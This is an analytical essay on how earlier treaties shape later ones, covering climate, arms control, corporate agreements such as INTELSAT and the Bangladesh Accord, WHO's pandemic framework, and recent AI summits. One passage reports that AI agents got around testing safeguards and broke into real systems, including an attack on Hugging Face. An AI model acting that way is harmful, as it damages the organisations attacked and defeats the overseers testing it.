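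The 2018 split led to a dispute over the text of the rules. The Russian-sponsored resolution that created one of the two new groups listed thirteen rules, some of them reworded, and attributed them to the earlier expert reports. The United States and European governments voted against it, saying it distorted what everyone had agreed. Both groups still returned to the original eleven rules in 2021, and the expert group added guidance on how to apply each one.

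The norms are still voluntary, and no UN body decides who was responsible for an attack. One of the eleven norms covers deliberate damage to critical infrastructure. In December 2015, months after the experts reported, hackers cut power to more than 200,000 customers in Ukraine. The United States later charged Russian military intelligence officers over the attack, which Russia denies carrying out. Governments have since quoted the infrastructure norm when condemning such attacks.

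### Telling precedent from other causes

Resemblance between two treaties is weak evidence that the earlier one influenced the later one, because the same problem, negotiators or balance of power could have produced both. Each of these explanations implies a different outcome when circumstances change.

| Possible cause of the resemblance | What one would expect | What would point to precedent |
|---|---|---|
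| Similar problems | Terms suit the new problem and change with it | Terms stay after their reason has gone |
| The same negotiators | Terms fade when those people leave | Newcomers keep the terms or object to losing them |
| The same balance of power | Terms change as power shifts | Terms outlast the power that produced them |

Negotiating records are also useful evidence of influence, especially when they show that drafters chose an earlier text as a model before deciding what the new treaty would say. But delegates may cite a precedent to justify something they wanted anyway. Similarly, a government that objects to a term because of the precedent it would set may expect others to use the term against it later, or may only want a polite excuse. Terms that remain after the reason for them is gone are stronger evidence, though the countries that benefit from them may simply be defending their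 interests.

The record is strongest for ozone and climate, since the 1990 report recommended the ozone format before the climate negotiations opened. Some people worked on both, including Reinstein and the British lawyer Patrick Széll, who had published articles on both ozone treaties and chaired the legal drafting group at Kyoto. Their presence could explain similar wording, but not why Annex I outlasted the OECD membership on which it was based. The United States accepted a special fund for the ozone treaty only with a clause stating that the fund set no precedent.

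Reinstein also describes a personal quarrel between the chief American and European negotiators in the ozone talks. It created "bad blood" that, in his view, carried over into the climate negotiations, an effect that comparing the treaty texts would not reveal.

The evidence that the INF Treaty guided START is almost as good, because American officials publicly called the INF inspections a precedent three years before START. But the parties, the leaders and much of the problem were the same, and the two sets of talks had run alongside each other in Geneva. The Soviet Union had also accepted inspections of military exercises in Europe in 1986, so its policy on inspections was already changing before the INF Treaty.

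The INF Treaty put monitors at the Soviet plant in Votkinsk because the plant made a permitted missile with a stage that looked like part of a banned one. Under START, the monitors counted new mobile missiles, and in 2010 negotiators dropped the monitoring. Each time, the governments seem to have considered whether it was still worthwhile. The INF precedent probably saved START's negotiators months of drafting and gave them tested procedures, but it is unlikely to be why START had inspections.

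Members of the biological weapons convention decided to study verification in September 1991, a year before negotiators finished the chemical treaty. Evidence about Iraqi and Soviet weapons programmes gave them reason enough to want inspections without that treaty as a precedent. The chemical treaty probably explains why the draft had the kind of organisation and the mix of visits and investigations that it did. It only partly explains the draft's rejection, because Washington also had doubts that would have applied to other designs.

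The cyber norms survived a sharp decline in relations between Russia and the United States and the departure of many of the original diplomats. The dispute over the Russian rewording also suggests that governments thought the original wording was worth protecting. Precedent preserved a shared vocabulary for accusing other states.

### The sceptical reading

A sceptic can accept all these borrowings and still think that precedent explains almost nothing important. Governments that cannot agree on cuts will settle for a convention about research and principles. The European Community and Japan blocked cuts to CFCs in 1985, and the United States, the Soviet Union, Japan and the United Kingdom resisted firm targets for carbon dioxide in 1989. Both deadlocks led to the same kind of treaty, and the second could have done so without the ozone treaty as a precedent.

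There were also too many models for any one to be decisive, and a historian could have found a precedent for whatever climate negotiators chose. The UNFCCC review of 1996 covered treaties on whaling, oil tankers, endangered species, labour and trade, and it concluded that governments had "considerable flexibility". It found lighter duties for developing countries in a 1973 labour convention and a 1979 trade decision, so climate negotiators could have thought of the idea without the Montreal Protocol.

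Governments settled the most important points by bargaining. The 1996 review listed Montreal's transfers of production rights as a rare example of a market method in an environmental treaty. But Kyoto's emissions trading came from the United States and its allies, over the objections of many developing countries. Around 3.30 on the last morning, about 50 delegations spoke on it, and the chairman feared that it would "blow up the whole protocol". He saved the protocol by moving the clause to a separate article and leaving the rules for later. Depledge's history of the text attributes that outcome to the parties' demands and the chairman's improvisation.

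The sceptic can add that each successor's fate depended on the interests of powerful states. Inspectors counted missiles for as long as Moscow and Washington both wanted them to. One government's refusal ended the biological protocol. The cyber norms survived because states could repeat them without giving anything up. Annex I lasted because more than a hundred governments benefited from being left off it. Historians also choose cases where the resemblance is easy to see. Precedents that negotiators considered and ignored leave little evidence, so any collection of famous sequences will exaggerate how much precedents influence later agreements.

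This explanation is mostly persuasive. It accounts better than precedent does for the choice of a framework convention, the fate of the biological protocol and how long START lasted. It is least convincing on Annex I, because under Kyoto the countries on that list can be compared with the countries that were not.

Australia was on the Annex I list and had to fight at Kyoto for a lenient target, which let its emissions rise by 8 per cent. South Korea, a new OECD member with fast-growing emissions, received no target and did not have to fight for that exemption, because the Berlin decision had already excluded every country outside Annex I. South Korea's interests explain why it wanted to stay off the list, but not why other governments had to reopen a settled question before they could ask it for a target.

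As in the bargaining over inspection days, whoever wanted to change the old terms had to make the case for it. This held until the pressure for change became too strong. China had overtaken the United States as the largest emitter by about 2007, and in 2015 governments adopted the Paris Agreement, in which every country sets a target.

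## Agreements that companies and inspectors have joined alongside or instead of states

Only governments could join the Montreal Protocol, although chemical companies made the CFCs it restricted. The same was true of the failed biological weapons protocol, which would have required drug companies to admit visitors. Negotiators sometimes also want a company's own promise, usually because the company owns the equipment or controls the suppliers that the agreement depends on. The same reason may apply to AI, since companies own most frontier models.

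### Why a company cannot ordinarily join a treaty

Only states and international organisations have a general capacity to make treaties. The International Court of Justice applied this rule to an oil company in 1952. Iran had nationalised the Anglo-Iranian Oil Company's business in 1951, and Britain sued over the company's 1933 concession. To establish the Court's jurisdiction, Britain argued that the concession was also a treaty between the two governments, because the League of Nations had helped broker it. The Court held that it was "nothing more than a concessionary contract between a government and a foreign corporation", and dismissed the case.

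Governments can still use a treaty to promise one another that they will pass laws binding their companies, and a treaty can give companies or investors rights, like the ones Maffezini used against Spain. But negotiators who want a company to owe a duty directly to the other parties need a legal form other than a treaty.

| Legal form | What binds the company | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Treaty with a linked operating agreement | The operating agreement, which its government names it to sign | INTELSAT, 1964 and 1971 |
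| Private contract with arbitration | The contract, which courts can enforce | Bangladesh Accord, 2013 |
| Standard contract under an intergovernmental framework | A contract with the international organisation | World Health Organization influenza framework, 2011 |
| Joint declaration | Nothing in law | Christchurch Call, 2019 |

In the Christchurch Call, governments and technology companies promised to act against terrorist content online. If a company ignores its promise, nobody has a legal claim against it. Most AI texts that companies have signed are also legally unenforceable.

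### INTELSAT: one text for states and another for telephone companies

In the early 1960s, the United States wanted a worldwide system of communications satellites. Most other countries ran their international telephone lines through a ministry or a state body, but in 1962 Congress created a private company, the Communications Satellite Corporation (Comsat), with telephone companies among its shareholders. Comsat could not join a treaty, and a purely commercial contract would have left out governments.

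The solution was a pair of interim agreements in August 1964. Governments signed the first, which set out the system's purpose and how it would be run. Each government then either signed the second, more technical agreement itself or named a telecommunications body to sign it. INTELSAT's founders called the states "Parties" and the telecommunications bodies "Signatories", but both agreements were legally binding.

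The telecommunications bodies paid for the satellites and voted in proportion to their shares. Comsat began with 61 per cent and also managed the system. On important questions, a proposal needed 12.5 percentage points more votes than Comsat held, so Comsat needed partners, and the others could not act without it. Later members could take no more than 17 per cent in total, so Comsat's share could not fall below 83 per cent of 61, or 50.6 per cent.

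European governments disliked this arrangement but accepted it for a limited time. The interim agreement called for permanent terms by 1970. Talks began in 1969 and took more than two years, and the new agreements took effect in 1973. They kept the two linked texts and still based voting power on investment, but they tied each body's investment share to its actual use of the satellites. No board member could cast more than 40 per cent of the votes, and every state had one vote in an assembly. An international staff gradually took over management from Comsat.

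INTELSAT approved each ground station itself against technical standards, without independent inspectors, and could refuse to connect one that fell short. It could rely on this light system because a faulty station caused interference for everyone, including its owner. A 1965 supplementary agreement provided for arbitration between the telecommunications bodies. Under the permanent agreements, a three-member tribunal could give binding rulings in legal disputes involving states, telecommunications bodies or INTELSAT.

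Governments used the same pair of texts for Inmarsat, which they founded in 1976 to serve ships, and for the European organisation Eutelsat, whose permanent convention dates from 1982. The Soviet Union had stayed out of INTELSAT but joined Inmarsat, and named a state enterprise to sign the operating agreement. Following precedent probably saved the drafters work, but they also faced the same problem, since countries still organised their telephone services in different ways. The member states privatised all three organisations between 1999 and 2001, after most had opened telecommunications to competition. They kept a small treaty body to supervise the public-service duties that the new Intelsat company now owed under a contract.

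### The Bangladesh Accord and its rival

The collapse of the Rana Plaza building near Dhaka in April 2013 killed more than 1,100 people, most of them garment workers. Within three weeks, clothing brands including H&M and the owner of Zara had agreed to sign the Accord on Fire and Building Safety in Bangladesh with two global union federations and their Bangladeshi affiliates. More than 200 companies eventually joined. No government signed. Companies and unions had equal numbers on the steering committee, and the International Labour Organization, a UN agency, provided a neutral chair.

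The agreement came together quickly in good part because an earlier text existed. In 2012 the American clothing group PVH and the German retailer Tchibo had signed a fire safety agreement with unions and campaign groups. That agreement needed four companies to take effect and never got them. After the collapse, the unions had a draft ready that two companies had already accepted. The disaster explains why the other companies signed, and the draft probably helps explain why they signed a binding contract with unions rather than another voluntary code.

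The steering committee appointed a chief safety inspector, whose engineers visited about 1,600 factories. By October 2014, first inspections of 1,106 factories had found more than 80,000 hazards. The brands paid for the inspections according to how much they bought from Bangladesh, up to $500,000 a year each. Factory owners had to make the repairs. They had not signed the Accord, but brands had to stop buying from any supplier that refused to cooperate after warnings. Brands also had to agree commercial terms that made the repairs affordable.

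The steering committee heard disputes first, and either side could then go to binding arbitration. Courts in most countries would enforce the result under a 1958 convention on arbitral awards. In 2016 the unions brought two cases against brands, whose names remain confidential, for failing to make suppliers carry out repairs on time. The arbitration clause left several procedural points open, and the two sides spent months on preliminary questions. Both brands settled by January 2018, one for $2.3 million, most of it for repairs at more than 150 factories.

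Some American retailers, including Walmart and Gap, refused to sign the Accord. Gap objected to the risk of lawsuits in American courts. In July 2013 these retailers launched the Alliance for Bangladesh Worker Safety, which copied the Accord's five-year term and also inspected factories and published the results. No unions signed it, and the duties that members could enforce against one another were mostly financial. The two groups used a common technical standard, so competition between them weakened enforcement more than it lowered building standards. The Alliance closed in 2018, and some of its members started a successor without unions.

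Brands and unions agreed a second version of the Accord in 2017, which filled gaps in the arbitration clause by naming The Hague as the seat and specifying the procedural rules. But factory owners and the Bangladeshi government wanted foreign brands to hand over control, and a case in the Bangladeshi courts threatened to close the Accord's Dhaka office. Under a 2019 settlement, a new national council took over the inspections in June 2020. Factory owners hold a third of the seats on its board. In 2021 brands and unions signed an International Accord that kept their duties to each other enforceable, and they extended the model to Pakistan in 2023. Levi Strauss and two other companies used a similar structure in Lesotho in 2019 to address sexual harassment at a supplier's factories.

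### Contracts for a future influenza pandemic

States played a larger part in the third case, though they left the companies' commitments to be set in contracts. In 2007 Indonesia refused to share H5N1 bird flu samples with World Health Organization (WHO) laboratories without a binding agreement on benefits, as *Attitudes towards transfers of human tissue samples across borders* recounts. It objected that companies could use its samples to make vaccines it could not afford. Talks failed in 2009 over whether contracts for samples should include benefits and whether recipients could patent the products. In 2011 every member state accepted the Pandemic Influenza Preparedness Framework, according to WHO's progress report on 2024, *Pandemic Influenza Preparedness Framework*.

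The framework is a non-binding resolution, but a company that wants virus samples from WHO's laboratory network must sign a binding contract. WHO's 2011 model contract requires a maker of vaccines or antiviral drugs to choose at least two of six commitments. For example, it can donate at least 10 per cent of its vaccine production during a pandemic, reserve at least another 10 per cent for WHO at affordable prices, or license its technology to manufacturers in developing countries. WHO can negotiate the vaccine percentages within a range of 5 to 20.

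The signed contracts vary widely, even though they are called "standard". Morich, Strobeyko and colleagues (2026), in *Governing Pandemics Snapshot*, report that many vaccine makers promised to donate 8 per cent and reserve 2 per cent. One supplier promised 25 million syringes, while some universities only agreed to "consider contributing". The model contract requires binding arbitration if negotiation fails, but each pair of signatories settles the conditions, liability and governing law. One Japanese manufacturer agreed to arbitration in Geneva, while some other contracts begin with non-binding conciliation.

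Manufacturers that use the laboratory network also pay an annual contribution, which they divide according to their sales of seasonal influenza products. Morich and colleagues put the total since 2012 at $355 million, or 97 per cent of the expected payments. Nobody inspects the companies' factories under the framework. A company must report to WHO if it passes samples on, and the recipient normally needs a contract too. In 2019 governments extended the requirement to some indirect uses of the samples, according to the second edition of WHO's *Pandemic influenza preparedness Framework*.

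WHO's *15 years of PIP implementation* counts more than 100 contracts, which secure about 11 per cent of future pandemic vaccine production. The promises are untested because there has been no influenza pandemic since 2009. Rourke (2019), in *Access by Design, Benefits if Convenient*, doubted that the vaccines would arrive. Countries that supply viruses have no contract with the companies that use them, so these countries depend on WHO to enforce the promises. Some contracts also have confidential terms that excuse a company from its obligations during events beyond its control, which sometimes include an influenza pandemic. *Pathogen dematerialization and the ABS loophole* adds that WHO has had less bargaining power as an intermediary than governments expected.

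### The framework as a baseline for the pandemic talks

In May 2025, after COVID-19, governments adopted the Pandemic Agreement, a treaty that covers far more than influenza. They left the rules for sharing pathogens and the resulting vaccines and other benefits to an annex. The treaty cannot open for signature until they finish the annex.

The new pandemic agreement already borrows from the influenza framework. The phrase "on an equal footing", which treats virus samples and vaccines as equally important, comes from the framework's 2011 statement of purpose, reproduced in the Pan American Health Organization's *Pandemic influenza preparedness Framework*. Bangladesh's proposal to WHO for the annex uses the same words. Participating manufacturers would aim to provide 20 per cent of their production during a pandemic, at least half of it as a donation, according to the Lowy Institute's *World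 Health Assembly adopts historic pandemic agreement*.

Those percentages equal the first two options of the 2011 model contract added together, and are almost twice what WHO has secured. If negotiators took the number from the framework, they started from the options it published rather than from what WHO had obtained under it. The match doesn't prove copying, because COVID-19 had also given poorer countries reason enough to ask for more.

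About 100 developing countries want binding contracts and guaranteed access to vaccines. Their main groups submitted draft contracts that would leave less to individual negotiation than the influenza contracts do. Richer countries prefer more voluntary and flexible commitments from industry, and open access to genetic sequences. Hindustan Times' *No consensus among WHO member states on pathogen Access and Benefit Sharing* reported in July 2026 that developed countries wanted companies to be able to use the sequences anonymously. WHO would then be unable to tell which companies owed anything in return.

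Third World Network, an advocacy group that supports the developing countries, called the influenza framework a precedent and complained that the draft annex defined manufacturers more narrowly. The framework's 2011 definition includes companies that develop a product but pay others to make it. The EU opposed including developers. It also proposed wording to ensure that the annex would not affect how the influenza framework operates. *WHO Member States proceed carefully with PABS negotiations* (Ramakrishnan, 2026) reports that in October 2026 negotiators had still not settled whether the new definition would exclude influenza viruses.

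The framework's weaknesses have also shaped the proposals. WHO had let laboratories send influenza samples before the recipient had signed a contract, because contract talks were delaying shipments. To address this, *Towards an Operative Pathogen ABS System* (2026), from the South Centre, a research organisation of developing countries, would have countries' duties take effect only after a minimum number of manufacturers had joined. Adam Strobeyko, a contributor to the Snapshot, recommends standard clauses on liability and disputes, strict limits on secrecy, and a rule that a pandemic does not excuse a company from its contract. He would leave the benefits themselves open to negotiation, since companies might otherwise not sign.

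Manufacturers would gain some protection too. Under the 9 March version of WHO's *Draft PABS Annex text* (2026), a company that complied with its contract would face no additional benefit-sharing measures on the same matters. This limit would make signing more attractive to companies, but a government that later wanted better terms would have to renegotiate them through WHO.

The funding model is harder to reuse. Influenza vaccines sell every year, in a market worth about $9 billion in 2025, whereas a vaccine against an unknown virus may have no buyers until an outbreak. Suerie Moon, writing in the same collection as Strobeyko, therefore suggests mandatory government contributions at first, with access fees for companies and royalties later. As a warning, she cites the treaty on plant genetic resources, whose benefit-sharing fund raised $36.9 million in 16 years, with only 2 per cent coming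 from users of the shared seeds.

The talks missed their May 2026 deadline, and governments extended them for a year. A ninth round ended on 13 November with "significant progress" but no annex, according to Boursorama's *Des "progrès" en vue de finaliser l'accord de l'OMS sur les pandémies* (2026). Three more rounds will follow between January and March, and WHO's *Member States reiterate commitment to finalize Pandemic Agreement PABS Annex* (2026) gives May 2027 as the new target. Negotiators have phrases, figures and a list of mistakes from fifteen years of experience with the framework, but they have not settled who should bear the cost. By January 2026, the United States had made 15 bilateral deals that offer aid in exchange for samples and outbreak data, which may give some poorer countries less reason to hold out for the annex.

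### When inspectors have rights of their own

Before the Accord, a clothing brand or factory usually hired and paid the firm that inspected it, so an inspector who reported too many faults could lose the client. In August 2012, the Ali Enterprises factory in Karachi received a certificate for good working conditions. Three weeks later, a fire there killed more than 250 people, many of them trapped behind barred windows and locked exits.

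The best test of this problem comes from pollution checks in the Indian state of Gujarat, where factories chose and paid their own auditors. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) reports an experiment with 473 factories. For about half of them, the researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them a fixed fee from a common fund and rechecked some of their readings. These auditors were 80 per cent less likely to report falsely that a factory met the pollution limit, and the factories then polluted less. The experiment changed payment, selection and rechecking together, so it cannot show the effect of payment alone.

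The Accord made similar changes by contract. Its chief inspector could not work for any of the companies, unions or factories. The steering committee could not interfere with how he scheduled inspections or published reports unless there was clear evidence of misconduct or incompetence. Factories and brands received each report within two weeks, and the public within six. A brand therefore could not suppress a finding it disliked or dismiss the inspector over it. An evaluator working under an ordinary contract with an AI company has these protections only if the company agrees to them.

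The inspector still depended on others for enforcement. He was not a signatory, so he could not take a brand to arbitration. The two cases of 2016 went ahead because unions had that right and the money to use it. He could declare a building dangerous, but the decision to close it belonged to a review panel that the Bangladeshi government had set up. The panel also protected factory owners against mistakes by a foreign engineer. If the Accord had given inspectors the same independence without making unions a party, a brand could have ignored a damning public report.

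Inspection rights in a treaty can also be fragile if the inspected side has a say in who inspects it. Under standard nuclear safeguards agreements, a state can object to individual inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency. In September 2023, Iran used this power to exclude several of the agency's most experienced enrichment experts. The agency kept its legal right to inspect, but had to do so without the people who knew the sites best.

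## What AI agreements between states have passed on so far

No AI agreement between governments has yet created inspectors, so later agreements can borrow mostly wording. Drafters who name an earlier agreement clearly had it in mind, but they may have taken nothing else from it. An unusual phrase that reappears is better evidence of borrowing. A shared idea is weak evidence, because governments reading the same news may arrive at it separately.

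### From Bletchley to the Call for Control

In November 2023 the British government hosted the first AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park. The EU and twenty-eight countries, including the United States and China, agreed in the Bletchley Declaration that frontier AI could cause "serious, even catastrophic, harm". They said developers had a "particularly strong responsibility" for safety, and promised one another little beyond research and more meetings.

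In a statement annexed to the Seoul Declaration of May 2024, governments presented their plans for joint research as following on from the Bletchley summit. In the Paris statement of February 2025, they commended both earlier summits but left out Bletchley's main point, the warning of catastrophic harm, and gave more space to access, jobs and energy use. The United States and Britain declined to sign the Paris statement.

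The text of the September 2026 Call for Control published by the President of the Republic of Finland never mentions Bletchley but addresses many of the same issues.

| Subject | Bletchley Declaration, 2023 | Call for Control, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Danger | "serious, even catastrophic, harm" | "serious risks to safety and security" |
| Testing | "systems for safety testing" | "mandatory pre-deployment testing and independent evaluation" |
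| Companies' openness | "increased transparency by private actors" | "transparent safety protocols" |
| Role of people | "appropriate human oversight" | "human direction, oversight and control" |
| Poorer countries | "address the development gap" | "without widening the gap between countries" |
| Joint institutions | "internationally inclusive network of scientific research" | "an international institution, able to set standards" |

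The Call covers the same subjects as the Declaration but neither cites it nor repeats its wording. In it, the leaders welcomed "recently launched initiatives" and asked states to build on "existing international mechanisms" without naming any.

Recent events explain most of the resemblance. The leaders pointed to AI systems that had got around testing safeguards and broken into real computer systems. The Straits Times' *Singapore joins EU and other nations in call for control* identifies these cases as an attack by OpenAI's agents on the AI software repository Hugging Face in July, and hacks of other organisations by Anthropic's and Meta's models during testing, which both companies disclosed. After these incidents, a government might well have asked for compulsory testing even if it had never heard of Bletchley.

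The term "frontier AI" is what a later agreement most likely took from an earlier one. At Bletchley, governments described it as highly capable general-purpose models that match or exceed the most advanced ones at the time. In 2026, leaders used the term in the title of their document without defining it. But companies and journalists had been using it for years, so the leaders may have taken it from ordinary speech.

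Some of the Call's demands have no equivalent in the Bletchley text. Governments would share reports of serious safety incidents, and evaluators would get enough access to judge a model's risks. The proposed institution would enable verification and bring states together "when capability thresholds are crossed". At Seoul, ministers from 27 countries and the EU had already agreed to identify the thresholds at which a model's risks would be severe without safeguards. The Call does not propose any thresholds itself.

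The meaning of "mandatory" is unclear. In the Call, the leaders demand that companies include mandatory testing in their safety protocols, but they do not say who would enforce it. A later negotiator could cite the Call in support of a legal requirement, and an opponent could reply that it only asks companies to adopt an internal rule.

The Call asks for more than the Declaration did, but fewer of the countries that matter most to frontier AI signed it. Of the 28 countries at Bletchley, ten were on the launch list. The 18 missing include the United States, China, Britain, France, India, Japan and South Korea. The other ten countries on the list had not signed at Bletchley themselves, though four of them (Denmark, Estonia, Finland and Latvia) belong to the EU, which had. *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call* (Stanciuc, 2026) lists 21 countries a day after the launch, one more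 than the original list. In November, France published a separate text, the Élysée's *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (2026).

UN Secretary-General António Guterres has so far repeated the Call's language most clearly. According to Hindustan Times, he urged member states to explore an institution that could set standards, enable verification and convene countries at specified thresholds. This is almost word for word the Call's third demand. But he was endorsing the Call, and nobody has yet had to negotiate over that wording.

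### A binding treaty that few later texts mention

The Council of Europe's convention on AI, which opened for signature in September 2024, has a stronger legal form than either text. Governments that join must ensure that public authorities, and companies working for them, use AI in ways consistent with human rights, democracy and the rule of law. These duties apply throughout an AI system's life. They include assessing risks and, "where appropriate", testing the system before its first use.

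The hardest issue in the talks on the Council of Europe's AI convention was how to treat private companies that don't act on behalf of public authorities. The United States, which took part as an observer, wanted the treaty to concentrate on public bodies, while the European Commission wanted it to cover companies too. Under the compromise in Article 3, each state must address the risks that these companies create, but may choose how. It can apply the convention's principles and obligations to them directly or take "other appropriate measures". The state declares its choice when it signs or ratifies, and can change it later. Two parties could therefore treat the same company differently without breaking the treaty.

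The exemptions are also wide. A state need not apply the convention to activities that protect its national security, although those activities must still respect international law. The convention does not cover national defence. Research and development is exempt until a system is available for use, unless testing could interfere with human rights, democracy or the rule of law. Lawyers could argue either way about whether the research exemption would have covered the test in which models attacked Hugging Face.

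Parts of this treaty are copied from earlier texts. The Council of Europe's founding statute of 1949 provides that "matters relating to national defence do not fall within the scope" of the organisation, and the convention repeats that sentence with only the last words changed. Its definition of an AI system comes from the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), which had revised that definition in November 2023. Under both versions, an AI system "infers, from the input it receives, how to generate outputs" that "can" (OECD) or "may" (Council of Europe) influence physical or virtual environments.

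The Council of Europe's AI convention and the EU's AI Act, both from 2024, use most of the OECD's definition of an AI system. If a future treaty contains this definition too, its drafters could have taken it from any of these texts, just as two trade agreements can resemble each other because both copied World Trade Organization rules. The OECD's wording has influenced later texts more visibly than any wording original to the convention.

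Later agreements show little sign of using the convention as a reference. In Paris in 2025, governments recalled the Council of Europe's work in a long list that also included UN resolutions and the African Union's AI strategy. The Call for Control does not mention the convention, although the EU had ratified it four months earlier and Canada, Iceland, Moldova and Norway had signed it. This may be because the convention concerns how those who use AI treat people, while the Call is about models that escape their developers' control. Slow ratification has also made the convention less useful as a reference, because nobody can yet point to how it works in practice.

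### Human control, from nuclear weapons to military decisions

The United States and China have no AI treaty, but their leaders have twice agreed that humans must make some military decisions. In November 2024 Joe Biden and Xi Jinping met in Lima and affirmed the need for "human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons", in the White House's words. Asia Financial's *Biden, Xi Agree Humans, Not AI, Must Make Decisions on Nukes* reports that the official Chinese summary included the same point.

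A longer version of that phrase appeared in 2022, when the United States, Britain and France promised to keep "human control and involvement" for all actions "critical to informing and executing" decisions on using nuclear weapons. The United States put the same words into a declaration on military AI in February 2023, but removed them that November, when it launched a revised version with other governments. They reappeared in a document from a summit on military AI in Seoul in September 2024. About sixty countries endorsed that document, but China did not. Two months later in Lima, China accepted the short version.

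The Lima wording kept the core of the longer phrase but dropped the more demanding part. It covers only the decision itself, while "informing" a decision would include software that reads radar data or recommends a response. The omission doesn't prove that China objected to the longer phrase, since it may have refused the Seoul document for other reasons. Even so, this is probably the best example so far of wording carried over from one AI text to another.

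The Shenzhen understanding of November 2026 concerns military decisions in general. In The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent describes it in two different ways. He says that humans should take part in "any military decisions" that AI makes, and also that "no major military operation" should start without a human being involved. If a general ordered an attack and a drone then chose its own targets, this would break the first rule but satisfy the second.

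VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* reports that no written statement after the talks contained this agreement. Neither government has explained how the agreement would work or be monitored, according to TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*. Trump told reporters on 20 November that he and Xi would also set up "joint guardrails" on AI. WGCU's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers little results* (2026) found no details of what these would be or when the two sides would negotiate them.

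The Shenzhen understanding covers far more decisions than Lima did but seems to demand less. In 2024 the leaders affirmed human "control", whereas Bessent spoke of humans being "involved". An officer with ten seconds to approve a computer's recommendation is involved but may have very little control. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council told VOA that without clear limits, commanders under wartime pressure could come to rely on a machine's recommendations.

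It is hard to say whether Shenzhen built on Lima. Bessent did not mention the Biden statement in the remarks that Reuters reported, and the Trump administration had little reason to credit it. Regardless of Lima, both countries also have an obvious interest in preventing a machine from starting a war. There is more continuity on the Chinese side. According to The Tribune, Xi said in September that both countries had a responsibility to keep AI development under human control, and Rediff reports that he said much the same in Shenzhen. The leaders behind the Call used similar language. Governments can easily repeat such language because, like the UN's cyber norms, it commits them to very little.

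### "Super intelligence" or "artificial intelligence"

Between those two meetings, Trump and Xi agreed in Washington in September to hold a dialogue on AI and create a channel for incidents. Each government published its own list of results. The American wording below comes from The Korea Times, and the Chinese wording is translated from the list in etnet's *美國將「人工智能」改稱「超級智能」* (2026), a Hong Kong report on the change of name.

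| Subject | White House | Chinese foreign ministry |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose | "exchange views on risks and benefits related to SI" | exchange on AI-related risks and benefits |
| Next meeting | "by November 2026" | November this year |
| Incidents | "bilateral communication channel for SI incidents" | communication channel for AI incidents |
| Name of the technology | both leaders agreed to use "super intelligence" | not mentioned |

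The two accounts are so similar that they probably come from one negotiated text, though each uses a different name for the technology. Trump had told the UN General Assembly that week that American documents would use "super intelligence" and that he hoped other countries would follow. After the summit he wrote that Xi seemed to like the term. The Chinese ministry replied that it "respects the US side's wording", which Mint's *US-China AI hotline?* read as neither confirming nor denying his claim. China continued to use "artificial intelligence".

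The dispute could matter to later drafters because researchers already use "superintelligence" for a system far more capable than people, which does not yet exist. An article from VOA, which the US government funds, now explains that SI is "commonly known as artificial intelligence or AI". The same article quotes an American congresswoman, Yassamin Ansari, who wants to "ban artificial superintelligence", which in the administration's vocabulary could mean banning all AI.

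If a treaty created duties to report "super intelligence incidents", a state that wanted to hide one could argue that its model wasn't intelligent enough to count. A Chinese version with the usual word for AI would not settle the matter, because under Article 33 of the Vienna Convention an interpreter presumes that a term means the same in each authentic language and, if other methods fail, looks for the meaning that best reconciles them. A one-sentence definition would solve the problem if both sides agreed to it. Until then, China could make the small concession of accepting Trump's term in exchange for something it cares about more.

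Another phrase has already passed from one US–China summit to the next, although the two governments had never defined it in the same way. In May 2026 the White House described a "constructive relationship of strategic stability" with China, based on "fairness and reciprocity". *China and the U.S. Agreed to Strategic Stability in Beijing* (Liu, 2026) compared the two governments' accounts of the May meeting and found that they meant different things by the phrase. In September the White House repeated it and added "respect" to "fairness and reciprocity". Two days later, a Chinese spokesman, Guo Jiakun, described the AI talks as part of building that same relationship, according to Lianhe Zaobao's *AI合作机制偏美方思路？*.

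Bessent called the 2026 talks a "new dialogue", although American and Chinese officials had held formal AI talks in Geneva in May 2024. *US, China to meet again on AI safety in two months*, a news report from September, said he hoped the two sides could agree on the leading dangers, such as uncontrollable agents and hackers who don't work for any state. By November he expected them also to exchange "best practices" for testing advanced models before release, according to Sputnik's *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026). This overlaps with the Call's first demand, but Bessent proposed sharing experience, while the Call's leaders wanted mandatory testing.

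### Whose text will others start from?

One view is that whatever the United States and China agree will become the default for everyone else. The two countries have the strongest AI companies, and a global rule that either rejected would cover little of frontier AI. PBS News expresses this view in the title *A global AI safety strategy depends on U.S.-China cooperation* (2026). The Tribune fears that the two governments will settle definitions between themselves and then present them "to the world as fact".

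In other fields, wording from agreements between two countries has passed into wider ones. When Xi and Barack Obama announced their climate plans together in November 2014, they said a global agreement should reflect countries' differing responsibilities "in light of different national circumstances". Other governments accepted that phrase at a UN conference a month later, and it is in the Paris Agreement almost unchanged. In September 2015 the two presidents promised that their governments would not hack to steal trade secrets for their own companies. Britain and China made a similar promise in October, and in November the G20 adopted much of the American and Chinese sentence word for word. By 2018, however, American officials were accusing China of breaking its promise.

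In both cases the two governments had published a clear sentence that others could copy. The September 2026 accounts don't define an incident, and the Shenzhen understanding has no agreed text, so other governments have little to copy.

China does not present the bilateral talks as a model either. Reporters asked Guo whether the new mechanism followed the narrower American approach, focused on safety and warnings, and whether it could serve as a global framework. He answered that the UN should be the main channel for governing AI, but that China would keep talking to Washington. China also has its own organisation to promote. Asia Times (2026) reports that Chinese commentators boasted of the AI partnerships China formed with 28 nations, mostly in the Global South, at a Shanghai conference in July. If Beijing wants those countries to adopt its terms, it has a reason to keep a deal with Washington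 from becoming the standard.

The rival view is that middle powers are setting the standard while the two largest powers talk. The Call has the advantage of being a public text with specific demands, and leaders from Kenya, Singapore and Germany have signed it. Lawrence Wong, Singapore's prime minister, said that governments must keep looking for practical ways to involve more countries. Middle powers also have some direct leverage, because an AI company selling in the EU must follow EU law wherever its laboratories are.

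The treaty banning anti-personnel landmines shows what such a group can and cannot achieve. Canada and Norway led the campaign for it in the 1990s, and more than 160 states joined. The United States, China and Russia never did, so they were free to keep their mines. After Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine, several of Russia's neighbours decided they needed mines too. Finland, Estonia and Latvia, whose leaders all signed the Call, gave notice in 2025 that they were leaving the treaty.

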